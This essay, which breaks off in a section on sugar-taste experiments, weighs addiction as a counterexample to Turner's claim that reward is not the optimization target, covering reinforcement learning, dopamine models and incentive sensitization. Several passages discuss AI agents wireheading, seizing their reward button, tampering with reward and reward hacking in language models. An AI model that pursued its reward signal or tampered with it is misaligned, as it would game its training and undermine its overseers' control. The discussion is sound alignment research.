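# Drug addiction as a counterexample to the claim that reward is not the optimization target

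## The claim about reward and the objection from addiction

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called reward that scores the result, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Psychologists also use the word "reward" for food, money and praise, and neuroscientists often speak of the brain's "reward system", on which drugs such as cocaine act. So people easily conclude that a system that learns from reward will come to want it, and that a very capable one might want it as an addicted person wants a drug.

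Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, rejected that inference in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He held that reward shapes what a system comes to pursue during training, and that this is usually something other than reward. Addiction looks like a counterexample. Human brains seem to learn by something like reinforcement, drugs seem to act directly on the learning signal, and some people keep taking them even when this harms their health and families. If reinforcement can make a person seek reward, perhaps it can make a machine do so too.

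### How reinforcement learning works

The learner, or agent, is a program, an animal or a person that observes its situation and acts in it. The agent's policy maps situations to actions. In most current artificial agents, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, and the reward signal determines how they change.

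The simplest rule of this kind is an algorithm named REINFORCE:

new weights = old weights + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*, R is the reward that followed, α is a step size, and the last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable. Suppose a cleaning robot that sees litter can either pick it up or drive past, and starts with equal scores for both. It picks the litter up and receives a reward of 1. With a step size of 1 and the usual exponential rule for turning scores into probabilities, the chance that it picks up litter next time rises from 50 to about 73 per cent. A reward of 2 would have raised the chance to about 88 per cent, and a reward of 0 would have left it unchanged.

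In this rule, reward multiplies the change but is not part of the policy itself. The robot can learn from the number without receiving it as an input, predicting it or representing it in any way, and most of Turner's case starts from that fact.

Learning from reward also requires credit assignment, the process that determines which of the many things an agent did or thought before a reward are strengthened by it. In the robot, the gradient does this by making the largest changes to the weights that most affected the action. How brains do it is an open research question. Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope based shard theory, their account of human values, on credit assignment. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. CHAI's short summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of a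 person whose reward centre activates when a friend smiles. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke, and over many such events a friendship shard forms.

Wireheading means getting reward by acting directly on the mechanism that produces it, as with an electrode in the brain. The equivalent for a robot would be rewriting the program that computes its score, which researchers usually call reward tampering. Addiction comes up in this debate because drugs act on the brain much as the electrode does.

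### Turner's claim in its two senses

The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, describes the subject as learning what to do so as to maximize a numerical reward signal. Turner, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory and says he once believed this himself, thinks many readers draw two wrong conclusions from such sentences, one about what trained agents want and the other about what a reward function means.

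He claims that deep reinforcement learning agents (those whose policy is a neural network) will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily, meaning for its own sake and above other things. He gives the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The person thinks that it will be fun to see them, that the shop is nearby, and then that the slice is in front of them and they are hungry. They take a bite, and the taste triggers reward in the brain. Credit assignment strengthens many of the thoughts that led to the bite, so the person becomes more likely to have them in similar situations. Those thoughts were about friends, shops and food, not reward, so the evening does little to make the person care about reward.

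Turner then supposes that the person had instead been thinking that the pizza would be very rewarding, or that eating it would activate their reward circuitry. Credit assignment would strengthen those thoughts and make the person somewhat more inclined to act for the sake of reward, which Turner calls a path to wireheading. He adds that the person was probably also thinking about the door and the counter, so some credit would still go to ordinary thoughts about the world.

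He defines a reward optimizer, the end of that path, as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. In the pizza case, it would take the reward and skip the pizza. Because the definition is about choices, an agent can meet it without any inner representation of reward. This matters for addiction because a person can meet a definition of this kind without having heard of dopamine.

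He gives several reasons for doubting that training yields such agents. In his example, a human trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, and the robot comes to understand that the button drives its learning. The robot could seize the button, but its training has strengthened decisions about trash, not decisions made for the sake of the button. Moreover, a robot that cares about putting trash away would leave the button alone if it could foresee that pressing it would make it stop putting trash away. Turner thinks this is also why people usually don't wirehead. They care about dogs, for example, and wireheading would make them stop caring about dogs.

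An obvious objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward, so it should select for agents that try to get it. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive fitness but produced humans who want many things besides descendants. He also points out that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever always accompanies it. If the agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reward-seeking, goal-seeking and red-seeking alike. Critics have answered that other things seldom accompany reward perfectly. Wherever the score departs from the task, a policy that aims at the score will get more reward than one that aims at the task, and training will tend to favour it. That answer is strong for a clever agent with a flawed score, but weaker for an agent that settled on the task early and no longer tries the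 alternatives.

The other half of the claim is about what reward means. Designers commonly treat a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is. Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), illustrate the danger of a badly written reward function with King Midas, whose wish a genie carries out exactly as specified. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, likewise treats reward functions as imperfect expressions of human goals, often mixing what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. For Turner, a reward is the size and direction of a change to the agent, and like the strength of a chisel blow, it has nothing to do with goodness. His best example is reward shaping, where a designer may give a robot a small reward for approaching litter because it speeds up learning, without thinking that approaching litter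 is worth anything.

De Font Reaulx, in slides on what reward corresponds to in natural agents, presents the two ideas as competing demands. Reward should be simple enough to match innate signals that drive learning, but also something of basic value that an agent tries to achieve. It is hard to find one thing in a human being that meets both demands. Addiction is a problem for Turner's view of what agents come to want, but not for his view of what reward means. A drug that powerfully reinforces taking it, and does the taker no good, is a fair example of a learning signal that does not track value.

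### How far the claim reaches

Turner hedges that view in several places. He writes that reward is not "in general" what reinforcement learning agents optimize, and the heading of his main argument includes "probably". He thinks some people value reward for its own sake, and he expects intelligent agents to have secondary, weaker values around reward. He even grants that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. This does not quite make them reward optimizers, because he doubts that pleasure and the brain's learning signal are the same thing. But it is a large concession in an argument whose main example is pizza, and it shows how much the argument depends on what "reward" refers to in humans.

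He also accepts that some agents must optimize reward. One kind does so by construction: AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, would on his account wirehead. Other cases come from convergence theorems, which state conditions under which a learning algorithm is certain to arrive at the best possible policy. Value iteration, for instance, keeps an estimate of the worth of every state and repeatedly updates it:

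V(s) ← max over actions of [R + γ V(next state)]

The factor γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose staying at home yields a reward of 1 at every step forever, and a single reward of 1,000 lies fifty steps away. With γ at 0.99, staying is worth 100 and the journey about 605, so the final policy is to make the journey, even if the destination is odd or harmful. In Turner's example, the destination is a supply of cocaine on the other side of the world. The guarantee depends on the algorithm covering every state and action. Real agents cannot explore like that because many actions would kill them, so Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to them.

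In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient training. Policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used successor PPO, adjust the policy directly. Model-free methods do not plan with a model of what each action will lead to. A model-based agent plans by predicting outcomes and choosing among them, and if it ranks the outcomes by predicted reward, it is much closer to a reward optimizer.

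On a strict reading, this note excludes human beings from the claim, because people plan. Someone who crosses a city to find a dealer, for example, is using a model of the city. No fact about addicts could then refute the claim, but Turner could no longer cite people who don't wirehead as evidence for it either. He does not read the note so strictly, since the essay also gives his opinion that the key lessons apply to the general case, though the set-up will affect which values grow.

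The boundary is blurry because model-free training can produce a policy that tracks reward as it runs. On a slot machine with two arms, of which only the left pays, a simple network trained by REINFORCE learns to pull left. If the payout moves to the right arm, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly undoes the habit. A network trained by the same method can instead learn to follow the payout if it has a memory, sees its past payouts, and is trained while the arms switch many times. After training ends and its weights no longer change, this network pulls the wrong arm a few times after a switch and then changes over.

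Turner has since changed his mind about one argument. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), he recalls reasoning that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it took hold early in training, but that the agent would not yet know what reward was. People, for example, come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Language models, though, are trained on text about reward before any reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. He now considers direct reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. The same reasoning applies to some drug users. A person who takes heroin because they have heard how it feels starts out much like the pizza eater who was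 thinking about reward all along.

### The objection in five premises

Stated in full, the objection from addiction runs as follows.

1. The human brain learns by reinforcement, in the sense relevant to Turner's claim.
2. Drugs cause addiction by acting on the brain's reinforcement signal.
3. The addicted person pursues reward itself, and not merely things that reward followed in the past.
4. If Turner's claim is true, reinforcement does not produce agents of that kind.
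5. Artificial agents trained by reinforcement resemble human beings in the relevant respects.

If all five hold, the claim is false, and false of the artificial agents it was about. Each could fail separately.

Turner more or less accepts that the brain learns by reinforcement, writing that humans are probably reinforcement learning agents "in the appropriate ways". Others doubt that reinforcement explains enough of human motivation. The fear of death and the wish for one's children to do well do not seem to come from rewards received during a lifetime, and evolution may have supplied them more directly. If so, a person's resistance to drugs may also come partly from inherited motives, and would be weak evidence about a machine whose motives come only from training.

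Whether drugs act on the reinforcement signal is a question for neuroscience. The main rival explanations of addiction are that people take drugs for pleasure, to escape withdrawal, or because their lives offer little else. These can all be true at once, but the objection holds only if the learning signal explains a good share of addiction.

The objection depends most on the claim that addicts pursue reward itself. Someone who seeks heroin may want the drug, the feeling it gives, or the signal in the brain that strengthens the seeking. Only the signal is reward in Turner's sense, though the feeling is close to what most people mean by the word. If reward has strengthened a person's drug-taking, they will seek the drug whether or not they care about the signal, just as the trash robot seeks trash. So heavy drug use alone doesn't show whether they care about the signal. Turner's definition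 suggests testing this by offering the person a choice between the signal without the drug and the drug without the signal. One can at least imagine this choice with pizza, but when a drug's effect is the signal, the two options are hard to separate even in thought.

The fourth premise concerns logic and wording, and it fails if the claim allows exceptions.

Turner's claim is about deep reinforcement learning agents, not people, so the objection from addiction needs a step from humans to artificial agents. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* gives the shortest version of this step: AI systems, like humans, often learn by reinforcement, so an account of how a baby comes to value juice might apply to them as well. Turner could block the objection here by stressing how much brains differ from neural networks. But that would weaken his own argument, which uses the human case to explain why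 intelligent agents would refuse to wirehead.

### "Never" and "not by default"

Turner's claim is about what reinforcement produces by default, so a single addict who meets his definition of a reward optimizer does not refute it. To refute it, one has to show that learners of the relevant kind ordinarily become reward optimizers, or do so often enough that the word "default" no longer fits. If Turner had said that reinforcement never produces a reward optimizer, one such addict would be enough to refute him, at least for brains.

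Turner's claim is of the second kind. He writes that agents which strongly value reward cannot be ruled out, but that they are not the "overdetermined default outcome". His summary sentence, which says that agents "will not" come to value reward primarily, could be read as a universal law if taken alone. The existence of addicts does not refute him, because he already acknowledges that some humans strongly value reward and calls them the strongest remaining evidence for the other side.

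The weaker claim can still be challenged, depending on which people one counts. Addiction is the exception among all human beings, but many of them have never taken an addictive drug, and their restraint shows little about what happens once the reward signal has fired. People who have taken one are the better comparison, and the rate, severity and duration of addiction among them all bear on what the default is. Turner also advises keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can model the effects of pressing it, for much the same reason that one keeps cocaine out of a crib. So he does not expect every learner to be safe at every stage, and his default covers agents that formed other values first.

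The word "primarily" also limits which addicts count as counterexamples. A person who badly wants the drug but gives it up for a child or a job values reward secondarily, as Turner expects intelligent agents to. To be a counterexample, an addict must reliably put the drug first across their choices.

Even if addiction is rare, it could challenge the claim in another way. Turner wrote in 2022 that he knew of no tight mechanistic story by which a very capable agent would come to optimize reward above all, and that he would love to hear one. A well-understood account of how drugs turn ordinary learning into the pursuit of reward would be such a story. It would be consistent with the claim that reward is not the optimization target by default, but designers of artificial agents would learn from it which conditions to avoid.

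## How drugs act on the brain's learning signal

Researchers have tested the objection's first two premises, about how the brain learns and how drugs act on it, mainly by studying dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells release to influence others. The most relevant dopamine cells are in the ventral tegmental area, a small region of the midbrain, and their fibres run to the nucleus accumbens, near the base of the forebrain. Cocaine, heroin, nicotine and alcohol all raise dopamine in this pathway. Whether this supports the objection depends on dopamine's role in learning and on what "reward" means.

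### Three things called reward

When a rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet, a psychologist will usually call the pellet the reward. A neuroscientist may use the word for the burst of dopamine that follows, and most other people would use it for the pleasure of eating. For a robot in training, the reward is a number, so this ambiguity doesn't arise.

In brains, pleasure and the learning signal can occur separately. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) gives the example of a soda machine. A buyer who gets two sodas for the price of one becomes keener to use the machine, and a buyer who gets none becomes less keen. A buyer who gets the one soda they expected has nothing to learn but still enjoys the drink, so pleasure can occur without a learning signal. The reverse also seems to happen, since people who could stimulate their own brains through electrodes did not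 always find the most reinforcing spots the most pleasant. In rats, changing dopamine alters how strongly a reward reinforces behaviour but not the facial expressions that go with pleasure.

The dopamine burst is a better candidate for reward in Turner's sense than food or pleasure. Food usually sets off the burst, and pleasure may be a separate process. A drug that directly raises dopamine produces the signal without the outcome that normally comes before it.

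### Dopamine as a prediction error

On the leading theory, short bursts of dopamine carry a prediction error, the gap between how well things are going and how well the animal expected them to go:

prediction error = R + γ V(next situation) − V(present situation)

R is the reward just received, V is a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a situation, and γ is the discount factor, as before. After each step the learner corrects its estimate:

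V(present situation) ← V(present situation) + α × prediction error

where α is the learning rate. Computer scientists call this temporal-difference learning. It estimates the same kind of quantity as value iteration does, but from experience, one step at a time.

Suppose a light comes on shortly before a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1, with no discounting. At first the light has no value, so the juice produces an error of 1 and the light produces none. Over many trials the light's value rises to 1. The juice now produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0, while the light, which the monkey could not foresee, produces an error of 1. If the light comes on and no juice follows, the error is −1.

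Dopamine cells behave much like this. Wolfram Schultz and his team found that the cells fired in a burst when a monkey received a surprising reward, but not when a cue had already predicted it. With training, the burst moved to the cue, and the cells paused when an expected reward did not arrive. In 1996, Read Montague and colleagues recognized this pattern as the error signal of temporal-difference learning, and Schultz, Peter Dayan and Montague set out the match in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). Seriès, in *Examples of Reinforcement Learning Models applied to Computational Psychiatry*, quotes a description of the match as the "largest success of computational neuroscience". Data on how animals learn had inspired the algorithm, which partly explains the resemblance.

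The same theory explains an old finding about learning called blocking. If a light always comes before food, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If the experimenter then adds a sound to the light and food still follows, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The light already fully predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to drive further learning. Dopamine cells in monkeys also develop little response to the added cue.

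The match between dopamine firing and the algorithm's learning signal has a known flaw. Dopamine cells fire only about five times a second at rest and more than thirty times a second in a burst, so their firing can rise much further than it can fall. Redish (2004) pointed out in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* that the pause after a missing reward is much smaller than the burst after a surprising one. He added that the simple algorithm handles extinction poorly. In the algorithm, a cue that no longer brings reward just loses its value, whereas animals that have stopped responding to a cue can readily start again. This is a serious gap in a theory of addiction, because relapse is a large part of what needs explaining.

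If the theory is roughly right, the brain does learn by reinforcement in something like Turner's sense. The prediction error scales the change to the learner's estimates, much as reward scales the change to the policy in REINFORCE. But a prediction error reflects only the unexpected part of a reward. Expected pleasures produce hardly any of this signal, so a person who wanted to maximize it in ordinary life would have to keep arranging surprises. Widely used methods for training artificial agents, such as PPO, similarly subtract the reward that the agent was expected to get.

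### Challenges to the prediction-error reading

Since 2022 several groups have argued that dopamine encodes something other than prediction error. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine in mice and compared prediction error with a rule that works backwards: when something important happens, the animal learns what tended to come before it. The two rules agree on many of the classic experiments, but where they differed, Jeong and colleagues found that dopamine followed the backward rule. Qian and colleagues argued in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) that prediction error does fit such results if the model properly describes the animal's situation, including the waits between trials.

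In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023), Coddington, Lindo and Dudman tracked the movements of mice as they learned that a cue came before a reward. They found that dopamine acted more like a learning rate than an error. When the dopamine response was bigger, the mice changed their behaviour faster. This account is closer than the prediction-error theory to the training that Turner had in mind, because in it dopamine adjusts a policy directly instead of correcting an estimate of value.

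The dispute affects the details of how drugs disturb learning more than it affects the claim that the brain learns by reinforcement. On all of these accounts, dopamine helps determine what an animal learns, and experiments that use laser light to make dopamine cells fire support this directly. On the learning-rate account, a drug that raises dopamine would presumably make the user learn faster to repeat whatever they had just done. On the backward account, it would presumably mark taking the drug as an event whose causes are worth learning. But Redish's theory of addiction requires dopamine to be a prediction error, because the theory depends on what happens when that error can't fall to zero.

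### How cocaine, opioids and nicotine raise dopamine

Dopamine cells release dopamine into the narrow gap between cells and then take it back up through a protein called the dopamine transporter. Cocaine blocks the transporter, so dopamine builds up in the gap. Amphetamine, another stimulant, makes the cells release more dopamine.

Cocaine also blocks the reuptake of serotonin and noradrenaline, two other signalling chemicals, and experiments on mice have made it hard to say how much of its rewarding effect comes from dopamine alone. Many of these experiments test conditioned place preference: an animal gets a drug in one chamber, and the experimenter later checks whether it spends more time there. In *Cocaine reward and locomotion stimulation in mice with reduced dopamine transporter expression*, mice with very little working transporter came to prefer the cocaine chamber as much as normal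 mice did, at doses of 5 and 20 milligrams per kilogram. Mice with no transporter at all will even work for cocaine, although their dopamine is permanently high. However, Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, cite work by Chen and colleagues showing that cocaine must block the transporter to produce a place preference. Mice that grow up without the transporter may develop other ways of responding to the drug, which would reconcile these results. Dezfouli and colleagues conclude that dopamine is necessary for cocaine's euphoria but is not the only thing that determines it.

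Heroin, morphine and oxycodone work less directly, by activating the mu-opioid receptor, which normally responds to the body's own opioids. In the ventral tegmental area, cells that release the inhibitory chemical GABA limit the firing of dopamine cells. Opioids quieten these GABA cells, so the dopamine cells fire more. Mice without the mu receptor do not find morphine reinforcing, and rats will press a lever to have opioids delivered straight into this region.

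Rats will also press a lever for opioids delivered into the nucleus accumbens, though, and a review that Seriès reproduces in her lecture reports that they still do so after the dopamine fibres there are destroyed. So opioids seem to reinforce behaviour both through dopamine and independently of it. A defender of the objection can say that the brain's reinforcement signal must then include more than dopamine, which is probably true. But this makes the signal harder to identify, and an account of addiction based only on dopamine will explain heroin less well than cocaine.

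Nicotine activates receptors for another chemical, acetylcholine, on the dopamine cells, making them fire more bursts. It is a surprisingly weak reinforcer in the laboratory, given how many people smoke. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, note that its effects in animals depend heavily on the cues that accompany it, and that some researchers think it works partly by making other rewards more reinforcing.

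Nicotine and cocaine both raise dopamine, but in rather different ways. Nicotine increases the burst firing that is thought to carry the prediction error. Cocaine leaves more dopamine in the gap between cells after release, but it tends to reduce the firing of the dopamine cells because the extra dopamine activates receptors on them that inhibit firing. This does not fully settle how cocaine affects the error signal, since Dezfouli and colleagues cite evidence that the drug also causes brief surges of dopamine unrelated to what the animal is doing or seeing.

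### Redish's model of a signal that learning cannot cancel

In his 2004 paper Redish asked what would happen to a temporal-difference learner if a drug produced dopamine by chemical means. An ordinary reward teaches the learner less and less as the learner comes to expect it, until the error reaches zero and learning stops. A drug acts on dopamine however well the user has predicted its effect, so Redish supposed that it would go on producing a positive error for ever. He represented this with an added term D, the drug's own dopamine surge, and a floor beneath which the error cannot fall:

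error = max(R + γ V(next situation) − V + D, D)

Where there is a single step and nothing comes after it, this is simply

error = max(R − V + D, D)

Most of the drug's effect on learned value comes from the floor. In this example, the drug has an ordinary reward R of 1 and a surge D of 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the learner starts with no expectations, so V is 0. The table shows the value the learner assigns to taking the drug after various numbers of trials, alongside the values for an ordinary reward of the same size and for a version of the drug model without the floor.

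| Trials | Ordinary reward, error = R − V | D merely added, error = R − V + D | Redish's model, error = max(R − V + D, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.48 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 50.48 |

The learned value of the ordinary reward settles at 1, its actual worth. Simply adding D makes the drug's value settle at 1.5, so the learner treats the drug like a somewhat bigger meal and then stops learning. Redish's model behaves the same way for the first ten trials. Once the value passes 1, however, the error stays at 0.5, so each further trial adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the value grows without limit.

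Redish uses this to explain how casual use turns into addiction. Early on, people take the drug because R is high, but D matters more and more with repetition. D can be small. In his simulations it was 0.025, compared with a reward of 1. The simulated agents chose between food and the drug, and they picked the drug more often as they gained experience with it.

A large enough alternative reward could still draw an agent away from the drug. If the agent divides its choices in proportion to the values in the table, then after 100 trials it chooses the drug about 85 per cent of the time over food worth 1, and about 52 per cent of the time over food worth 5. After 1,000 trials, it chooses the food worth 5 only 9 per cent of the time. Redish thought this might explain why treatment programmes that give people vouchers for staying off drugs work only partly, and he expected them to work best early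 on.

The model also makes drug use less sensitive to price than the use of natural rewards. When Redish added a cost to each choice, consumption of natural rewards fell with a slope of −1.5 and consumption of the drug with a slope of −0.8. He contrasted the model with economists' theory of rational addiction, in which users maximize their own benefit over time and stay addicted because quitting hurts now and helps later. In his model, addiction is a mistake, because the agent eventually chooses the drug over larger rewards.

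That feature makes the model hard to use as evidence against Turner. The addicted agent gets less R than it could, so it is a poor reward optimizer. It doesn't aim at D either. D inflates the values of the situations that lead to the drug, and the agent seeks those situations because their values are high. A critic of Turner could reply that V is by definition an estimate of future reward, so an agent that chooses by V is trying to get reward and has been misled about where to find it. That reply is fair, but Turner had already accepted that agents that choose actions by predicted reward may be reward optimizers.

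### The blocking test and other predictions

Redish's model is unusually easy to test because the floor on its error has odd consequences, most strikingly for blocking. Even when a light fully predicts cocaine, the error is still at least D, so with the numbers above, a sound added later should gain value on every trial. The model therefore predicts that cocaine should never show blocking.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine, and found blocking. A cue that the rats had already learned to connect with cocaine kept them from learning about a new one. Dezfouli and colleagues say the prediction was wrong. Because the prediction follows directly from the floor, the result counts against the idea that made the model new, at least for cocaine and for the rats as a group. It doesn't count against the milder idea that cocaine temporarily raises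 a learning signal and so strengthens cocaine-taking more than its ordinary worth would justify.

Marks and colleagues found a similar problem in 2010. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and cut the dose on the other. In Redish's model, any dose adds a surge, so the remaining lever should keep gaining value even at the lower dose. If rats instead learn what dose to expect, the lever should lose value. The rats' behaviour did not fit Redish's model.

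The model did better with its prediction that an experienced user should show two bursts of dopamine, one at the learned cue, which produces a prediction error, and one at the drug, which produces its own surge. Phillips and colleagues had already seen dopamine rise at both points in rats that had learned to connect a light and sound with cocaine. Aragona and colleagues confirmed the double burst in 2009, but found that the cue set off dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens and the drug in its shell. The model has a single error signal, so it doesn't explain why the bursts occur in different places, or whether a surge in the shell trains the same behaviour as a burst in the core.

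Jaffe and colleagues thought that Panlilio's result might be peculiar to cocaine. If the prediction error depends on burst firing, then nicotine, which increases burst firing, would be a better test. For ten days, some of their 134 male rats got food pellets or nicotine infusions together with a light or a tone, while others got the cue and the reward at separate times. For four more days, a second cue came on with the reward, which created the usual conditions for blocking in the rats that had already learned the first cue. The rats could then press a lever that switched on the second cue, and the experimenters used the share of presses on that lever to measure how much the rats had come to value the cue. A share of 0.5 means that the rats had no preference between the levers.

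With food, the second cue's share was 0.59 in rats that had learned the first cue and 0.69 in rats that had not, so the first cue partly blocked the second. With nicotine, the shares were 0.57 and 0.55, so there was no blocking. The seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue also responded more for the second, with a share of 0.74, compared with 0.50 for the rats that had responded least. The food rats showed no such difference.

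In his 2021 chapter, Redish reads this as a vindication of his model because most rats showed normal blocking with nicotine and only the high responders did not, as the model predicts for addicted animals. The data support this reading only weakly. The nicotine rats as a group showed no clear sign of having learned about the second cue even when nothing blocked that learning, and blocking can't be shown to be absent when there is so little learning to block. The difference in blocking between food and nicotine was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08). The remaining evidence is a contrast that rests on seven rats the experimenters selected for responding strongly to a nicotine cue. A minority of animals may plausibly learn about drugs differently from the rest, since only a minority of users become addicted, but this experiment does little to establish it.

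### Repairs to the model

In the original paper, Redish called it "highly unlikely" that the value of a drug could grow without limit, and suggested that the brain compensates by becoming less responsive to dopamine. He tried multiplying every R and D by a factor that shrinks by 1 per cent each time the agent takes the drug. With the numbers used above, the value of the drug would then level off at about 5.4. The error would still never quite reach zero, so the blocking problem would remain largely unchanged.

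Dezfouli and colleagues offered a more thorough repair. In their model the brain measures each reward against a running baseline, and only what exceeds the baseline teaches anything:

error = max(R − V + D, D) − baseline

The baseline has two parts. One is the animal's recent average reward. The other starts at zero, rises slightly with each dose of the drug, and gradually falls when the animal receives natural rewards. With D at 0.5, a baseline of 0.3 cuts the growth in the drug's value from 0.05 to 0.02 per trial, and a baseline of 0.5 stops it. If the baseline rises further, the value falls, as it did somewhat after long use in their simulation. Because the error can now reach zero, a well-learned cocaine cue can block learning about a new one, as Panlilio and his colleagues had found.

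The baseline also accounts for a finding that Redish's original model left out, that long-term cocaine users respond less to other rewards, including money and sexual images. The repaired model subtracts the raised baseline from every reward, so with a baseline of 0.5, the learned value of an ordinary reward of 1 settles at 0.5. Independent evidence supports a change of this kind. Ahmed and Koob found that rats with long daily access to cocaine needed increasingly strong stimulation to activate their reward system, while the threshold of rats with short access did not change. Brain scans of heavy users also show a lasting drop in one type of dopamine receptor.

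This repair bears on the objection from addiction because it attributes less of addiction to the drug's action on the learning signal. In Dezfouli and colleagues' model, part of the problem is that everything else has lost value, so a person might keep taking a drug even after its own value has stopped rising.

Other models explain most animals' drug use without a runaway signal. Tsibulsky and Norman proposed in 1999 that rats press a lever for cocaine to keep the amount in their bodies at a fixed level, which explains why they press faster when each dose is smaller. Keramati and colleagues later added a learning component, because a fixed level alone could not explain what happens when rats get longer access to the drug. Redish has suggested that such models may describe ordinary users, while his own may describe the minority who lose control. That would fit the failed predictions, but he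 acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the rats that most overvalue cocaine are the same ones in which blocking fails.

Redish had earlier treated the dopamine surge as the explanation of addiction, but *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) describes it as one of several ways that decision-making can go wrong. A person may also discount the future too steeply, form rigid habits sooner than usual, or be mistaken about what a drug will do, like a teenager who starts smoking because he thinks it will make him attractive. The teenager's learning signal may be working normally, at least at the start. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) goes further and criticizes the prevailing disease and compulsion models for neglecting addiction's psychological and social sides. The second premise therefore holds in a weak form, in which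 the dopamine surge is one cause among several and its share varies by person and by drug.

Gambling can produce a condition similar to drug addiction with no drug involved, so it helps show how much of the explanation has to be chemical. In 2007, Redish and colleagues modeled gambling with a learner that must work out both what kind of situation it is in and what that situation is worth. A win raises the value of the current situation, but after a loss the learner concludes that it was in a different situation, so the loss does not count against the wins. The simulated gamblers were especially susceptible to near misses and to large early wins, which many problem gamblers remember having. Here an ordinary reward signal, unaltered by any drug, trains a damaging pursuit of the machine or table that paid out.

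## Wanting a drug without liking it

In Redish's model a drug gains learned value with every dose, and the user keeps choosing it because that value is high. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, had proposed a different theory in 1993. They started from cases that didn't fit most researchers' view that people first take drugs for pleasure and later to escape withdrawal. Nicotine gives little pleasure and cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, but people become addicted to both. People also relapse months after detoxification, when withdrawal is long over.

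Robinson and Berridge explained these cases by separating wanting a drug from liking it. They argued that drugs can make some people want them more and more without the drugs becoming any more enjoyable. If so, pleasure can't explain how hard addicts pursue drugs, and anyone who thinks addicts pursue reward itself has to say what else the reward might be.

### How cues gain their pull

In this theory, wanting, or incentive salience, is the pull of a reward or a cue for it. A cue with incentive salience attracts attention, draws a person or animal closer and triggers an urge to get the associated reward. Liking is the pleasure of having the reward. Both can occur without awareness, so Robinson and Berridge put the words in quotation marks to distinguish them from conscious desire and pleasure. Someone may sincerely desire to stay off cocaine and still want it in this sense.

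The theory has changed little since 1993. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024), repeated doses with breaks between them make the dopamine systems of vulnerable people react more strongly to the drug. This change, called sensitization, can last for years after the final dose. Because dopamine produces wanting and not liking, a sensitized person wants the drug more without enjoying it more.

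Suppose a man who is vulnerable to addiction smokes cocaine at weekends in a friend's kitchen. Each binge makes his dopamine system more reactive, and the pipe and the kitchen come to trigger it themselves because they so often precede the drug. A year after he quits, he sees a pipe and feels an urge that lasts for seconds or minutes. Between these urges, his dopamine may be normal. Stress, excitement or a single dose can strengthen the urge, which may be why one hit so often leads to another.

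Critics have often assumed the theory requires the pleasure to fade. Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking declining moderately. They wrote in the same paper that there was little objective evidence for such a decline, and they now say that liking may fall or stay level. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which people who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Wanting can therefore grow faster than liking in someone who still likes the drug a great deal, and pleasure is probably still one of that person's motives.

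Others think that the misery of withdrawal drives addiction in its later stages. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs to avoid withdrawal, but point out that if this explained addiction, detoxification would cure most addicts. One study found no lasting mood disturbance in cocaine users over 28 days without the drug.

They don't claim that the theory covers everyone who uses drugs, or even everyone who uses them heavily. They report that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4 per cent of people who receive opioids for pain go on to problematic use. These figures also matter for Turner's claim about what reinforcement does by default. Most people who take opioids do not end up organizing their lives around them, but there are many exceptions, including the quarter or more of people who try heroin and become addicted.

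### Dopamine and the taste of sugar

Most tests of reward in animals measure wanting, through how much an animal eats, what it chooses or how hard it will work. Berridge used facial expressions to measure liking. Newborn babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and apes, monkeys and rats do much the same. An experimenter can put the taste straight into a rat's mouth through a tube, so the rat reacts without having to seek it.

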